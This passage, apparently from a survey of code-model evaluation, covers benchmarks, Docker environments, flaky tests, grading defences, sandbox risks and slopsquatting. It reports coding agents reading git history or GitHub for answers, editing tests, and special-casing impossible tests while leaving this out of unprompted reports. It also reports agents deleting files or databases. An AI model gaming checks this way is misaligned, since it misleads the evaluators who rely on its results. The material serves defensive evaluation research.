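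A model's score in one language can reflect more than its knowledge of that language. A small open model, Qwen3.5 9B, got 29.9% of its Ruby translations and 9.2% of its Perl translations right. After Yuki and colleagues trained it further on translation, those scores rose to 86.8% and 67.8%. Such large gains are hard to explain by new knowledge of Ruby or Perl alone. Across all 25 languages, the trained model solved 3,129 more cases and had 1,684 fewer compile failures, which had causes as simple as a missing `end` at the close of a Julia function. The original scores probably depended heavily on whether the model's output fitted the signature and tests around it.

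### Judging only what a program reads and prints

When a test calls a function inside the program, its signatures, test values and equality checks all depend on the language. A test can avoid this by running the whole program on text input and checking the text it prints. ProgramBench, described above, judges rebuilt programs this way. *Agnostics* (Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to languages for which little training data exists.

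They first had a language model rewrite existing tasks. One MBPP exercise is to write a Python function, `is_not_prime`, and its tests check that the function returns False for 2 and True for 10. In the rewritten task, the program reads one whole number and prints one line containing "True" or "False". The two tests become pairs of input and output text, 2 with "False" and 10 with "True". The model's instructions require exact formatting conventions, such as the number of decimal places and whether commas or new lines separate the values.

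Adding a language then takes a configuration file of four or five entries. For R, these are a command that installs a common set of packages, the name of the file where the harness saves the model's program, a command that runs that file, and text for the model's prompt. The prompt text shows how to read input, because R has three ways to do it and only one works everywhere. The harness takes the program from the code block in the model's answer, so it doesn't need cut-off markers. Once the framework existed, adding OCaml and Fortran, which MultiPL-E's original 18 translators don't cover, took less than an hour each.

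Typical mistakes involve formatting. Lua and Julia programs print `true` in lower case by default, but the `is_not_prime` tests still require Python's `True`. The task statement mentions the spelling, so it is fair to count this as a failure to follow instructions, but not as a failure to recognise primes. The language model that rewrites the tasks can also introduce errors.

The tasks that Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues used must also have a single correct answer, so that one text comparison is enough to check each case. Tasks with more than one correct answer would need a checker, which could be written in any language because its input would also be only text.

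Programming-contest problems suit the method well because many already use text for input and output. Of the 880 problems in one version of LiveCodeBench, 499 did, and Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues turned these into a benchmark for any programming language. Qwen 3 32B, an open model, solved 26% of them in Julia and 22% in Lua, but only 2% in OCaml and 1% in Fortran. Claude Sonnet 4, then a leading commercial model, solved 6% in both OCaml and Fortran. These 2025 results are weak evidence about the best current models, but they show that a model's Python score can be a poor guide to its ability in other languages.

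CodeScope, an older benchmark, uses the same kind of test for program translation among 14 languages. Its official script checks each program on only one input, although every task has several. When Yuki and colleagues used CodeScope, they used every input. They also ran the reference solutions first and removed 65 of the 5,382 tasks because the reference solution failed a test.

### What translated problems leave out

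A translated HumanEval problem is still a short exercise written for Python. Cassano and colleagues call this the main threat to their results, because programmers use Bash, Rust and R for very different work, but the benchmark tests all these languages on the same tasks.

The translators further narrow what the tests cover. Much of the difficulty of Rust lies in deciding which part of a program owns a piece of data and which parts only borrow it. Cassano and colleagues couldn't infer from a Python signature when borrowing would be appropriate, so every Rust function in MultiPL-E owns its inputs. A model could do well on the whole set without ever writing a signature that borrows. Text-based tests also check only the final output, not how the parts of a program fit together.

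The alternative is to write tasks for each language from the start. Kumarappan, Golnari and colleagues (2026) did this for six languages in *DevBench*. They studied records of more than a billion code completions suggested to programmers at work and identified six kinds of situation that were common and difficult. Three language models then wrote tasks from 36 prompts, one for each combination of language and situation. Each task is a piece of code with a gap, and hidden tests check how the model being tested fills it.

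The tasks differ by language, and so do the steps for running them:

| Language | Examples of what the tasks use | How the harness runs the code |
|---|---|---|
| Python | decorators, context managers | separate process with a 30-second limit |
| JavaScript | closures, proxies | Node.js |
| TypeScript | type guards, conditional types | compile to JavaScript, then Node.js |
| Java | streams, sealed classes | direct compilation, or the build tool Gradle if the code needs outside libraries |
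| C# | LINQ queries, memory spans | simple run command, or a full project build for outside packages |
| C++ | smart pointers, move semantics | g++ or clang++, with settings for the libraries that the code includes |

Smart pointers, for instance, are C++ objects that free memory once nothing uses it. Python frees memory automatically, so no exercise translated from Python would require them. The harness also installs missing packages by itself, which creates its own security risks.

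Kumarappan and colleagues started with 2,052 candidate tasks. Automatic checks removed 89 faulty ones, 41 were dropped because they were too similar to existing benchmarks, and reviewers rejected 122, which left 1,800. The review team had three people with experience in all six languages, and at least two of them reviewed each task that reached them. They most often rejected a task because its code looked like a textbook example.

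The best model in the evaluation, GPT-5.5, solved 43.5% of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 40.5% overall but only 9.9% in C#, which Kumarappan and colleagues interpret as a real weakness in that language. A fault between the model and the harness could also explain the low score. Mistral Medium 3.5 did about as well overall as other models of its size, but its C# code had a measured similarity of 0.00 to the reference code, and none of its first lines matched. Its similarity scores in the other five languages were between 0.67 and 0.74. Even poor C# would share some words with the reference, so empty or unusable output seems more likely in Mistral's case. Separate steps for each language create more places where such faults can go unnoticed, so a very low score in one language is a reason to read the raw outputs.

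### What stays expensive for rare languages

It is now easy to translate tests into a rare language, but harder to find correct programs to go with them. Yuki and colleagues needed such programs as training material, and began with 11,124 short Python programs and their tests. MultiPL-E's rules produced usable tests for 11,070 of them in JavaScript and for 10,011 in Ada, a language used in aviation and defence. A language model then tried to write a passing program for each task in each language. It succeeded for 91.3% of the JavaScript tasks, 39.8% of the OCaml tasks and 15.9% of the Ada tasks.

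A low figure could mean that the model writes poor Ada or that the translated tests are faulty. C# is a common language but reached only 53.9%, so the model's weak knowledge of a language is probably not the whole explanation. Yuki and colleagues argue that a rule-based translation is exactly as trustworthy as the original Python test, but this holds only if the rules are right. A faulty rule causes the same error in every problem that uses it, and detecting it takes someone who knows the language well enough to examine the failures.

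The evaluator also has to keep a working compiler or interpreter for every language. Yuki and colleagues considered it impractical to run 25 of them at every training step, so they trained a second model to estimate whether a translation was correct. They still had to run more than ten million translations in the 25 languages to get that model's training examples.

Test suites take the most work to carry into *domain-specific languages*, which serve a single field. Examples are Verilog for designing chips, Cypher for querying databases of connected records, and SMILES for writing down molecules. Many of these languages have no functions to call, so a translated assertion has nothing to test. Cassano and colleagues left out SQL, the standard database language, because Python's types don't correspond to SQL's tables.

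*DSL-Bench* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, November 2026) covers 18 such languages. Each has its own syntax checker and *semantic validator*, which checks whether the output does what the task requires. For Verilog, the validator simulates the circuit. For Cypher, it runs the query and compares the results. For SMILES, it converts the model's answer and the reference answer to a standard form, because the same molecule can be written in different ways (`CCO` and `OCC` are both ethanol). For Lean, a language for mathematical proofs, it checks the proof and rejects any that uses commands for skipping a step.

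On average, the syntax checkers accepted 31.4% of the outputs and the validators accepted 11.6%, so counting every output that passed the syntax check as a success would have given nearly three times as many successes. Zhou and colleagues tested seven models and left out the leading commercial ones, so the figures don't represent the best that AI can do. Differences among the languages explained 77% of the variation in scores, and differences among the models explained about 8%. Part of the 77% may come from differences in how strict the validators are. The validator for Vega-Lite, a language for charts, checks the structure of the chart description, which is easier to satisfy than a simulation with many inputs. Zhou and colleagues treat comparisons between the languages as diagnostic because no single standard of correctness covers all 18.

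Zhou and colleagues reused existing tasks and validators for 12 of the languages. For two others they reused the tasks but rebuilt the validators, and for the remaining four they built both. They also inspected 20 outputs per language by hand to check whether the validators' decisions matched the tasks. The four new sets are small, with 83 tasks for Nextflow, which describes data processing in biology, 36 for the circuit language Verilog-A, 30 for the game language GDScript, and 25 for UFL, which expresses equations for scientific simulations. In the UFL set, solving one more task raises a model's score by four percentage points.

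## Building the environments and grading the runs

One Python installation is enough to run all 164 HumanEval problems, but testing a change to a real project requires the project as it stood just before the change, often years ago, along with package versions that still work together and a command that runs the tests. If any of these is wrong, the tests fail whatever the model wrote. *BeyondSWE* (2026), a benchmark for coding work that goes beyond fixing one bug in one project, describes the usual obstacles: packages that have disappeared, libraries that have dropped old functions, and compilers or system libraries that the project needs but doesn't list.

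Even widely used benchmarks have such faults. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired or removed 480 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark that OpenAI had recommended and then dropped. In 247 of the 480, the main defect was in the environment or the grading software. For example, one test from the Go project teleport needs a program called SoftHSM, which the environment didn't include, so the test skipped itself and the grader counted the skip as a failure.

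### From an old version to a working environment

Most evaluators use Docker, which runs programs in *containers*. A container is an isolated set of processes that has its own file system but shares the operating-system kernel of the machine it runs on. It starts from an *image*, a stored file system with all dependencies installed. A *Dockerfile* is a text file with the commands that build the image.

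In BeyondSWE, an AI agent starts from a container with plain Ubuntu Linux, downloads the project and switches to the version just before the change. It tries to run the existing tests, installs whatever is missing, and repeats this until they run. The commands that worked go into a Dockerfile so others can rebuild the environment.

The evaluator then checks the environment with two runs. With no change to the code, the tests for the new behaviour should fail and the others should pass. With the reference solution applied, all the tests should pass. If the reference solution fails, something is wrong with the environment or the tests. If an empty solution passes, the result doesn't depend on the model's work. Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe *LEGO-RL*, a Huawei system that trains coding agents with test results as the reward. In about 2.5% of the tasks they inspected, the grading script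 itself applied the reference solution, a fault that running an empty solution would expose.

These checks show only that one correct solution can pass. In *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) examined what happens to other correct solutions when the grader has no network. Such a grader needs a local store of packages, and the simplest way to fill it is with the packages that the reference solution uses. Ding and colleagues rebuilt such a store for 11 Go tasks in which the reference solution changes a package version. The reference solution passed on all 11. The benchmark had also accepted 15 solutions from AI models on seven of these tasks, but six of them failed because the store lacked the package versions they needed. All six passed once Ding and colleagues added those versions.

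They had picked the 11 tasks because the problem seemed likely there, so six in 15 is not an estimate of how common it is. In a broader sample, where the grader had no network and used the packages already in the image, none of 59 accepted Go solutions failed. Even so, an evaluator with several accepted solutions to a task can run them all in a new environment, which takes only machine time.

Each run also needs limits on time and memory. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* allowed 8 processor cores and 16 GB of memory per task, so a machine with 128 GB could fit eight tasks in memory at once. Ding and colleagues allowed about half as much memory per task, and the tests for four tasks from one JavaScript project ran out of memory.

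Sometimes the better fix is to run fewer tests or fewer parallel workers. The original SWE-bench Pro harness ran every test in a Go project, even when the task concerned one package. Dan and colleagues limited 253 tasks to the relevant packages, which ended the memory failures and timeouts in those tasks. They also found a Python tool that started up to 128 parallel workers for small test files and then crashed with the message "no tests ran", so they capped it at four workers.

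### Storage and machine time

A project's image contains an operating system, a language installation and many packages, so it often exceeds a gigabyte. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares the storage needed for several collections of bug-fixing tasks, including SWE-Gym, SWE-smith and SWE-Mirror, which are used mainly for training.

| Collection | Tasks | What the evaluator stores | Total | Per task |
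|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | 2,400 | one image per task | 6 TB | 2.5 GB |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | one image per task | 605 GB | 1.21 GB |
| SWE-smith | 50,000 | shared images | 295 GB | 5.9 MB |
| SWE-Mirror | 60,000 | shared images | 100 GB | 1.6 MB |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | cached Python environments | 89 GB | 178 MB |
| SWE-smith | 50,000 | cached Python environments | 13.5 GB | 0.27 MB |

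Sharing images between tasks saves the most space. In SWE-smith, a language model inserts artificial bugs into existing projects, so many tasks can use the same version of a project and the same image. This is harder with real historical bugs, since each belongs to a different version. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) describes a compromise in which an agent builds environments for at most ten changes per project, and the system tries each remaining change in the nearest existing environment.

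The last two rows of the table show Yuan and colleagues' own method, which uses no images. They keep one shared installation of each Python version. For each task they prepare a *virtual environment*, a folder of about 100 MB that holds the task's packages and uses the shared Python. They compress this folder and the project's code into archives. To start a task, the system unpacks the archives into a private directory and uses Linux kernel features to confine the task's processes there. The method suits Python projects that need no special system software, and Yuan and colleagues warn that its isolation is too weak for untrusted code.

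They also timed both methods while training small models on SWE-smith tasks, with 128 environments running side by side. The table gives the average seconds per task for their smallest model, and its last row gives the total for a benchmark of 500 such tasks.

| | Containers | Cached Python environments |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the environment | 89 s | 24 s |
| The model's work, with a 300-second limit | 277 s | 248 s |
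| Running the tests | 15 s | 10 s |
| Total for 500 tasks | 53 hours | 39 hours |

Preparation alone takes 12.3 hours with containers and 3.3 hours without. These hours are summed across environments, so with 128 environments running in parallel, the 53 hours would pass in about 25 minutes. The saving shrinks under heavy load because one machine can't unpack so many archives at once. With 256 environments on one machine, preparation took 116 seconds without containers and 124 with them.

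Yuan and colleagues graded two models' solutions to SWE-bench Verified with both containers and their own cheaper system, and the verdicts were nearly the same. Their system rejected nothing that the containers had accepted, but it accepted 7 extra solutions from one model and 11 from the other, out of 500 each. They attribute all of these to shortcuts they took. In nine tasks, for example, many tests failed for reasons they couldn't find, and they counted these failures as passes. They estimate that such exceptions could shift a score by up to three percentage points, enough to reorder two models with similar scores.

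When the model works for longer, the environment takes up a smaller share of the time. Du and colleagues timed 3,699 training runs that averaged 920 seconds each. The agent's work took 841 seconds, preparing the sandbox took 22 and running the tests took 36. At that pace, 500 tasks run one after another would take 128 hours, including 8 for the sandbox and tests. A prebuilt image saves time mainly at the start of a run. A container started from one in about a second, compared with 36 seconds when Docker had to build the image from the Dockerfile each time.

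Half of the test runs finished within about 4 seconds, but the slowest 1% took more than 15 minutes. Du and colleagues therefore set a separate time limit for each stage, so that a stuck test run can't use up the time meant for the model.

### Environments built by agents

Working out how to install each project by hand is practical for a dozen projects but not for thousands, so researchers now use language models to do it. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) describes how one such system, Repo2Run, works. The model looks through the project's files, chooses a command, reads the result and decides what to do next. The system saves a snapshot of the container before any command that might change the environment, and restores that snapshot if the command fails. Once the tests can start, the system turns the commands that succeeded into a Dockerfile and rebuilds the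 environment from it to check that the Dockerfile works.

Many of the failures are ordinary. *daVinci-Env* (2026) reports that downloads repeatedly timed out in a pilot, and that rebuilds kept repeating steps whose results hadn't changed. Its developers prepared base images for Python 2.7 and 3.5 to 3.14, copied each project from a local store instead of downloading it, and told the agent to put the steps least likely to change early in the Dockerfile. Docker saves the result of each step as a layer, so after a failed attempt it only has to repeat the steps from the first change onwards.

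The share of projects that these systems get running depends heavily on what counts as running. *EnvAgent* (2026), a system for scientific software, counts an environment as executable if the image builds and runs. It succeeded in 66.7% to 90.7% of 54 attempts, depending on the language model it used, while two older systems succeeded in 37.0% to 51.9%. *DockSmith* (2026) cites a harder test, Multi-Docker-Eval, which has 39 projects in nine languages. Open models often succeed on fewer than 40% of them.

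Repo2Run only requires that the tests can start, even if they then fail. That makes sense for a project with genuine bugs, but a missing package can also make tests fail. *SetupX* (2026) is stricter and requires the project's tests and documented commands to run without any failure caused by the setup. It groups such failures into four kinds: incompatible packages, missing tools such as compilers, broken or incomplete installations, and a wrong way of checking the project. Telling setup failures from bugs in the project takes judgement, so SetupX has one model argue that the environment is faulty and another decide.

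### Unstable tests

Some tests pass on one run and fail on the next, although the code hasn't changed. They may depend on timing, on the order in which parallel tasks finish, or on a website. The usual way to catch them is to run the tests several times. BeyondSWE runs the tests for each task five times and discards tasks with inconsistent results. *SWE-Bench++* (2025) builds each environment three times, then runs the reference solution three times in separate containers, and keeps a task only if all the results agree.

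Rerunning tests catches the flakiest ones but misses many that fail less often. A test that fails once in twenty runs will pass three in a row 86% of the time and five in a row 77% of the time. Grading each solution three times and taking the majority verdict helps more. For this test, it cuts the chance of a wrong verdict from 5% to 0.7%, but takes three times as many runs.

Ding and colleagues measured how much instability remains in practice by rerunning 1,929 recorded evaluations from the Darwin Gödel Machine, an AI coding agent that repeatedly modifies its own code and scores the new versions on SWE-bench Verified. They ran each evaluation three times with four processor cores and three times with a quarter of a core. The 11,574 runs took 69 container-hours, or about 21 seconds each. Only two evaluations gave inconsistent results, both from the same task in the documentation tool Sphinx.

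Changes in the test setup had more effect. In 23 evaluations (1.2%), all six reruns gave a different verdict from the recorded one. Nine of these involved tests that fetch a web page, which the rerun containers couldn't reach. Seven came after a revision to the list of required tests. The other seven, all from one Django task, had no clear cause and didn't recur on a second machine. When Ding and colleagues replaced the old images with rebuilt ones, 16 majority verdicts (0.83%) changed. The same version of the agent ranked first each time, but it had led the runner-up by 13 tasks, so the top rank could have changed if the lead had been smaller.

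Reusing the same stored images is worth the space for anyone who compares scores over time. An evaluator should also run the reference solution many times before the experiment. In another part of their study, Ding and colleagues required every run of the reference solution to pass. It crashed intermittently on one task, which made the whole experiment inconclusive under their rules.

### What a failed run means

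A harness that records only "passed" and "failed" combines the model's mistakes with its own. Al Mamun and Uddin (2026), in *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation*, built a system that tests and repairs its own code, and it has to know which failures are worth repairing. Their harness separates build failures from failed assertions, enforces time limits, and has a category for test suites that can't load or report a result reliably. Nothing follows about the code from an unusable suite, so the system doesn't attempt a repair. The same distinctions are useful for scoring:

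| Outcome | Typical cause | How to count it |
|---|---|---|
| Build failure | The code doesn't compile or load | As a failure, if the reference solution builds in the same environment |
| Failed assertion | The code runs and gives a wrong result | As a failure |
| Timeout | The code is slow or stuck, or the machine is overloaded | As a failure, if the reference solution finishes well within the limit and a second run also times out |
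| Unusable suite | The tests can't load, or the report is missing | As no result, until somebody repairs the suite and reruns it |

Without these distinctions, a fault in the task setup can look like a decline in the model. In one training run by Du and colleagues, such a fault kept all but 60 of 172 attempts from reaching the tests, and the score on held-out tasks fell from 55.6% to 15.0%. In their main runs, they excluded attempts that ended in setup failures or ran out of clock time, which made up 2.4% to 7.1% of attempts, depending on the agent software. This is sensible in training, where a false failure gives the model the wrong signal. In a benchmark, dropping every timeout would inflate the score of a model that writes slow or endless programs.

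A time limit on the model's own work needs a different rule, because a model may finish the code and then keep checking it. Dan and colleagues allowed 50 minutes per task and graded whatever changes the model had made by the deadline. Gemini 3.8 Flash reached the limit in 78 of 642 tasks, and 65 of those attempts passed.

The verdict also depends on software that reads the tests' printed output. In 47 SWE-bench Pro tasks, this software assigned some JavaScript tests to the wrong file and left out some failures. Running a solution known to be wrong and checking that the expected tests are reported as failed can catch such errors.

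### Protecting the tests and the verdict

Generated code runs alongside the tests that grade it, often in the same process, so it can change its own result by altering the tests, the tools that run them or the files they read. This sometimes happens by accident. A coding agent has more opportunities because it can run commands for an hour before grading starts. It may also find a copy of the answer.

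The first protection is to remove the answer from the project's folder, which normally includes the project's full history and can therefore contain the change the model is supposed to write. Du and colleagues found that, before they added a defence, agents read this history in 4.6% to 20.5% of attempts. Their system now replaces the history with a single starting entry and restores the original just before grading, because some tests need it.

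Agents can also find solutions on the web. Dan and colleagues report that one leading model copied solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, and that it solved only 237 of those tasks after they blocked the site. Their harness now lets the sandbox contact only the server that runs the model. Du and colleagues enforce their network rules from a separate, higher-privilege process that the agent can't modify.

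These two measures can change scores a lot. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, published by the code-editor company Cursor, Jain compared SWE-bench Pro scores with and without them. With them, Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one point. Some of the lost points may have come from legitimate uses of the web, such as reading documentation. But when Jain had an AI auditor read 731 of Opus 4.8's attempts, it classified 63% of the successful ones as having retrieved a known fix.

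Another precaution is to keep the grading tests away from the model until it has finished. In Du and colleagues' early runs, agents edited test files in 2.4% to 19.4% of attempts. Some of these edits were probably innocent, since programmers often update tests along with the code. Du and colleagues' harness now waits for the agent to stop, reverses any edits to test files, and then adds the grading tests. Dan and colleagues do the same and also delete leftover files that could make Python load old code.

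Running the tests in a fresh environment keeps anything else the agent left behind from affecting the result. The original SWE-bench Pro harness ran the tests in the container where the agent had worked. Dan and colleagues instead save the agent's changes to the project as a *patch*, a file that lists the altered lines. They apply it to a new container from the original image and run the tests there. In a few attempts, agents that couldn't download a package had made a substitute for it outside the project's code, so their work passed in the agent's container and failed in the new one.

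Grading in a fresh container can also help attempts that don't cheat. In 13 attempts that Dan and colleagues graded in the agent's own container, the agent rebuilt part of a project with a different version of Node.js, the software that runs JavaScript outside a browser. This crashed the grader, and the attempts counted as failures.

Finally, a process outside the container should record the verdict. Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, built a harness that copies the agent's files only after the agent's container has stopped. The host machine runs hidden tests on the copy in new containers, then signs the result with a key that the agent can't reach. The harness also keeps a signed log of every command the agent ran, so that anyone with the records can recompute the verdict.

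These defences have limits. A fresh container doesn't stop a trick inside the patch, so Dan and colleagues also search patches for suspicious changes, such as a large new folder that imitates an outside library. Hiding the history and blocking the web don't prevent the model from using solutions it memorised in training. Cutting off the network during grading can cause the false fails that Ding and colleagues found. Dan and colleagues reopen the network for grading, after the agent has stopped, because 32 tasks have to download something.

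### How often models game the tests

Ghosh measured how often models exploit visible tests, using tasks from ImpossibleBench that no correct program can pass. ImpossibleBench alters programming problems from LiveCodeBench. One version of each problem has a test with the wrong expected result, and another has two tests that contradict each other. The model can see and run the tests, so if it passes, it wrote code to satisfy the tests rather than the task.

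Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180 impossible tasks (21.7%), Claude Opus 5.5 passed 5 of 180 (2.8%), and Claude Haiku 5.5 passed 2 of 120 (1.7%). Every time, the model had added a special rule for the faulty test. No model passed a task with contradictory tests, because one special rule can't satisfy both, so all of Sonnet's passes came from the other 90 tasks, a rate of 43%. An honest model has to fail all of these tasks, and models probably add special rules less often on ordinary ones. Sonnet passed 29 of 30 tasks in their unaltered versions.

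On the same 60 tasks, Sonnet gamed the tests 22 times with the standard prompt, once when a sentence was added telling it not to write special cases for tests, and 6 times when the added sentence was "This session is recorded." Neither addition reduced the number of honest passes on the unaltered tasks.

Ghosh also compared ways of detecting the gaming afterwards. The main experiment had 55 gamed passes. Fixed rules applied to the logs and changed files caught 27 of them, and a language model that read the full record caught all 55. Each method also flagged 5 of 202 honest passes, mostly for real but harmless behaviour, such as trying to install a package without a network connection. When Ghosh asked the models for a final report on their work, the reports always disclosed the special rule. Without that request, Sonnet and Opus mentioned it in none of their 52 cases.

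## What running untrusted code puts at risk

A generated program normally runs with the permissions of the person who started the harness. If that person can delete a folder, read a stored password or send data over the internet, so can the program. It could also tamper with its own test result.

Running model-written code requires caution even for short exercises. HumanEval functions like `has_close_elements` don't need access to files or a network, but OpenAI released the benchmark's harness with the execution line disabled and urges users not to enable it outside "a robust security sandbox".

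### What can be harmed

A *threat model* sets out what could be harmed, what could cause the harm and how anybody would notice. Six things are at risk when an evaluator runs generated code:

| At risk | Example of harm | How it would show |
|---|---|---|
| The host machine | A program uses up the memory | Slow runs, crashes |
| Files | A program overwrites or deletes a folder | Missing data, perhaps weeks later |
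| Credentials, such as passwords and access keys | A program copies a key into its output | Often not at all, until somebody uses the key |
| Other machines on the same network | A program changes a shared database | Errors in an unrelated service |
| Outside parties | A program attacks or floods a website | A complaint, or nothing |
| Other runs | A program leaves files that later tests read | Verdicts that depend on the order of the runs |

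Test results reveal little about this kind of damage. A function that returns the right answer and also deletes a folder passes its tests. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) uses the term *harmful success* for the same problem in coding agents, where the agent finishes an ordinary task but does unintended damage along the way, and the finished task reassures the user.

It's more reliable to inspect the environment after the code has run. *RedCode* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024), an early safety benchmark, gave agents 4,050 requests to run risky code in Docker containers, covering 25 kinds of risk. In one case, the code deletes the system file that lists the user accounts, and after the agent stops, a script checks whether the file is still in the container. Earlier benchmarks mostly asked a language model to judge the danger from a record of the agent's actions, which can lack the necessary information.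 Guo and colleagues could write these scripts because they knew what each piece of code would damage. An evaluator of ordinary code doesn't know that, so they have to decide in advance which files, processes and connections to compare before and after the run.

### Plain mistakes

A program can do harm by accident. A loop with a wrong condition can run forever, a list that keeps growing can use up the memory, and a wrong path can delete the wrong folder. A time limit stops the endless loop. Memory is harder to handle because harnesses run many programs at once, so one that uses too much can make correct ones fail.

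Most of the evidence on damaged files comes from coding agents working on people's own computers. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 207 reported incidents and exploits. In 44% the agent overwrote files, in 39% it deleted them, and in 17% it leaked secrets such as access keys. The harm reached beyond the project's folder in 42% of the reports. One agent erased a user's home directory, and another removed the entire set of build tools while trying to fix a missing header file.

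The damage from a mistake depends largely on what the agent can access. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recounts a practitioner's report of an agent that deleted a live database in nine seconds. The same credentials gave access to the backup store, so the backups were lost too. Other mistakes use up computing resources. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) gives examples of an agent stuck in a loop of failed file reads and a process that used 401% of a processor core, or about four cores at full load.

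Such accidents make up a growing share of recorded incidents. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) lists 199 incidents with AI agents from 2025 and the first ten months of 2026. Coding agents account for 67 of them, more than any other kind. Incidents without an attacker rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in 2026, while incidents with an attacker rose only from 50 to 59. In 25 cases the agent acted on the wrong environment, file, recipient or amount. More people used agents in 2026, and more were probably looking for such incidents, so the increase doesn't show that individual runs have become more dangerous.

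A model's refusals help least against this kind of harm. Guo and colleagues tested 19 language models in three kinds of agent software, and the agents were more likely to refuse code that would damage the operating system than code that was merely faulty. The models date from 2024, but the pattern probably still holds, because a command that deletes a system file is easier to recognize as dangerous than a subtle bug.

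### Harmful code learned from public sources

When OpenAI built its sandbox in 2021, it was also worried about the code its model had been trained on. Chen and colleagues noted that the intent behind publicly available programs is unknown, and that some of the code on GitHub is malicious. A model trained on such code might reproduce it.

*Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2025), a survey, lists flaws that models can pick up from uncleaned open-source code, such as memory errors and openings for SQL injection, in which an attacker hides database commands in ordinary input. These flaws are serious in a finished product but matter much less in a test, because nobody is attacking a function that exists for only a few seconds. Malicious code is dangerous even in a test, because it does its damage as soon as it runs.

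Models have learned some malicious code. Guo and colleagues gave their agents 160 function descriptions drawn from eight families of malware, and the stronger models wrote more effective malware. But the researchers prompted the models to write harmful code, which a benchmark of ordinary programming exercises doesn't do.

*Poisoned* training data could remove that reassurance. An attacker would publish code that pairs a harmful action with an innocent-looking situation, hoping that a model trained on it will repeat the action whenever the situation comes up. Reading the benchmark's prompts wouldn't expose this, and a few hundred harmless runs wouldn't rule it out, since the situation might not have come up in them. There is much less direct evidence for this cause than for the other three, but an evaluator who didn't train the model has no good way to exclude it.

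### Packages that do not exist

Generated programs also bring in other people's code. Python programs usually get their packages from the public registry PyPI, and JavaScript programs from npm. Anyone with an email address can upload a package to either, and neither reviews first uploads.

Language models sometimes name packages that don't exist, which researchers call *package hallucination*. An attacker can ask a model for code, note the names it invents and register a malicious package under one of them. Anyone who then installs that package at a model's suggestion gets the attacker's code. This attack is called *slopsquatting*. A package can run code during installation, so it can do harm before the first test starts. Harnesses that install missing packages automatically, such as DevBench's, are directly exposed.

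In the main study, *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) gave 16 models two sets of prompts. One set was questions from the programming site Stack Overflow, and a language model wrote the other from descriptions of the most popular packages. The models produced 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code.

Working out which packages each sample needed was harder, because the name in a program's import line can differ from the package's name. Python's `PIL` module, for example, comes from the Pillow package. Spracklen and colleagues therefore took names from install commands in the answers, asked the same model which packages its code required, and asked it separately which packages the task required. They then looked up every name in lists of all the packages registered on 10 January 2024.

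Of 2.23 million package names, 440,445 (19.7%) belonged to no registered package, including 205,474 distinct invented names. The average rate was 5.2% for the three commercial models, all from OpenAI, and 21.7% for the 13 open ones. Only about 7% of the outputs contained an install command, so most of the names came from the follow-up questions. The rates therefore describe how often a developer asking the model for help would be given a nonexistent package name, and are weaker evidence of how often a program would make a harness install the wrong package.

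Models repeated many of the package names they invented, which is what an attacker needs. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back all ten times for 43% of the prompts and never for 39%. They note that in 2021 OpenAI assessed the risk of models suggesting malicious packages as low.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they named didn't exist, about the same as for the commercial models of 2024. The one open model, DeepSeek V3.2, was no worse than the others. All five models invented 104 of the same names, so a single malicious package registered under one of those names could reach users of several companies'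 models. Package registries block some names, but PyPI's security team reported that outsiders could still have registered 41 of the names on an earlier version of the list of shared names.

Smaller models do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, an August 2026 test of eight models, found that 24.7% of the Python packages they named didn't exist. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the share was nearly half. These figures depend on how packages are counted. If the check had treated modules that come with Python as missing packages, the 24.7% would have been 32.3%. Churilov's first versions counted import names such as `PIL` as invented packages, and the corrections lowered every model's rate by about a fifth.

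A missing package usually just causes an installation error. It becomes dangerous only if somebody registers the name. Churilov found that 25 of 2,282 names invented by models (1.1%) had been registered within about six months. One of these packages contained malware, two were empty, and Churilov didn't inspect the other 22. Part of the list was accidentally public during that time. The public names were registered no more often than the rest, though the sample was too small to detect anything but a large effect. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

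In Churilov's experiment, about 4% to 6% of Python answers named at least one missing package, or 40 to 60 answers in a run of 1,000. If 1% of those names have been registered after six months, an evaluator who then repeats the run with automatic installation would install a stranger's package roughly once every two runs. Most such packages would probably be harmless. The estimate assumes that attackers choose names at random, but they would presumably prefer the ones that models invent most often.

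A package name invented by a model can attract many installations. Willison, in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, describes how the researcher Bar Lanyado registered a harmless package under one such name, `huggingface-cli`, as an experiment. It had 30,000 downloads in three months, though some of those were surely automatic. In one of the 2026 incidents described below, a malicious package was online for about an hour and was installed on 15 real systems, including a security company's malware scanner.

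Checking that a package exists is therefore not enough. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) tested coding models that run on a user's own computer. Half of the package names their detector flagged existed on PyPI, as poor-quality lookalikes of well-known projects.

### Agents that go past their limits

Unlike a model that only writes a function, an agent can run commands, see that something failed and try another way, for hours if the evaluator allows it. This persistence helps the agent fix bugs, but it can also lead the agent to work around restrictions.

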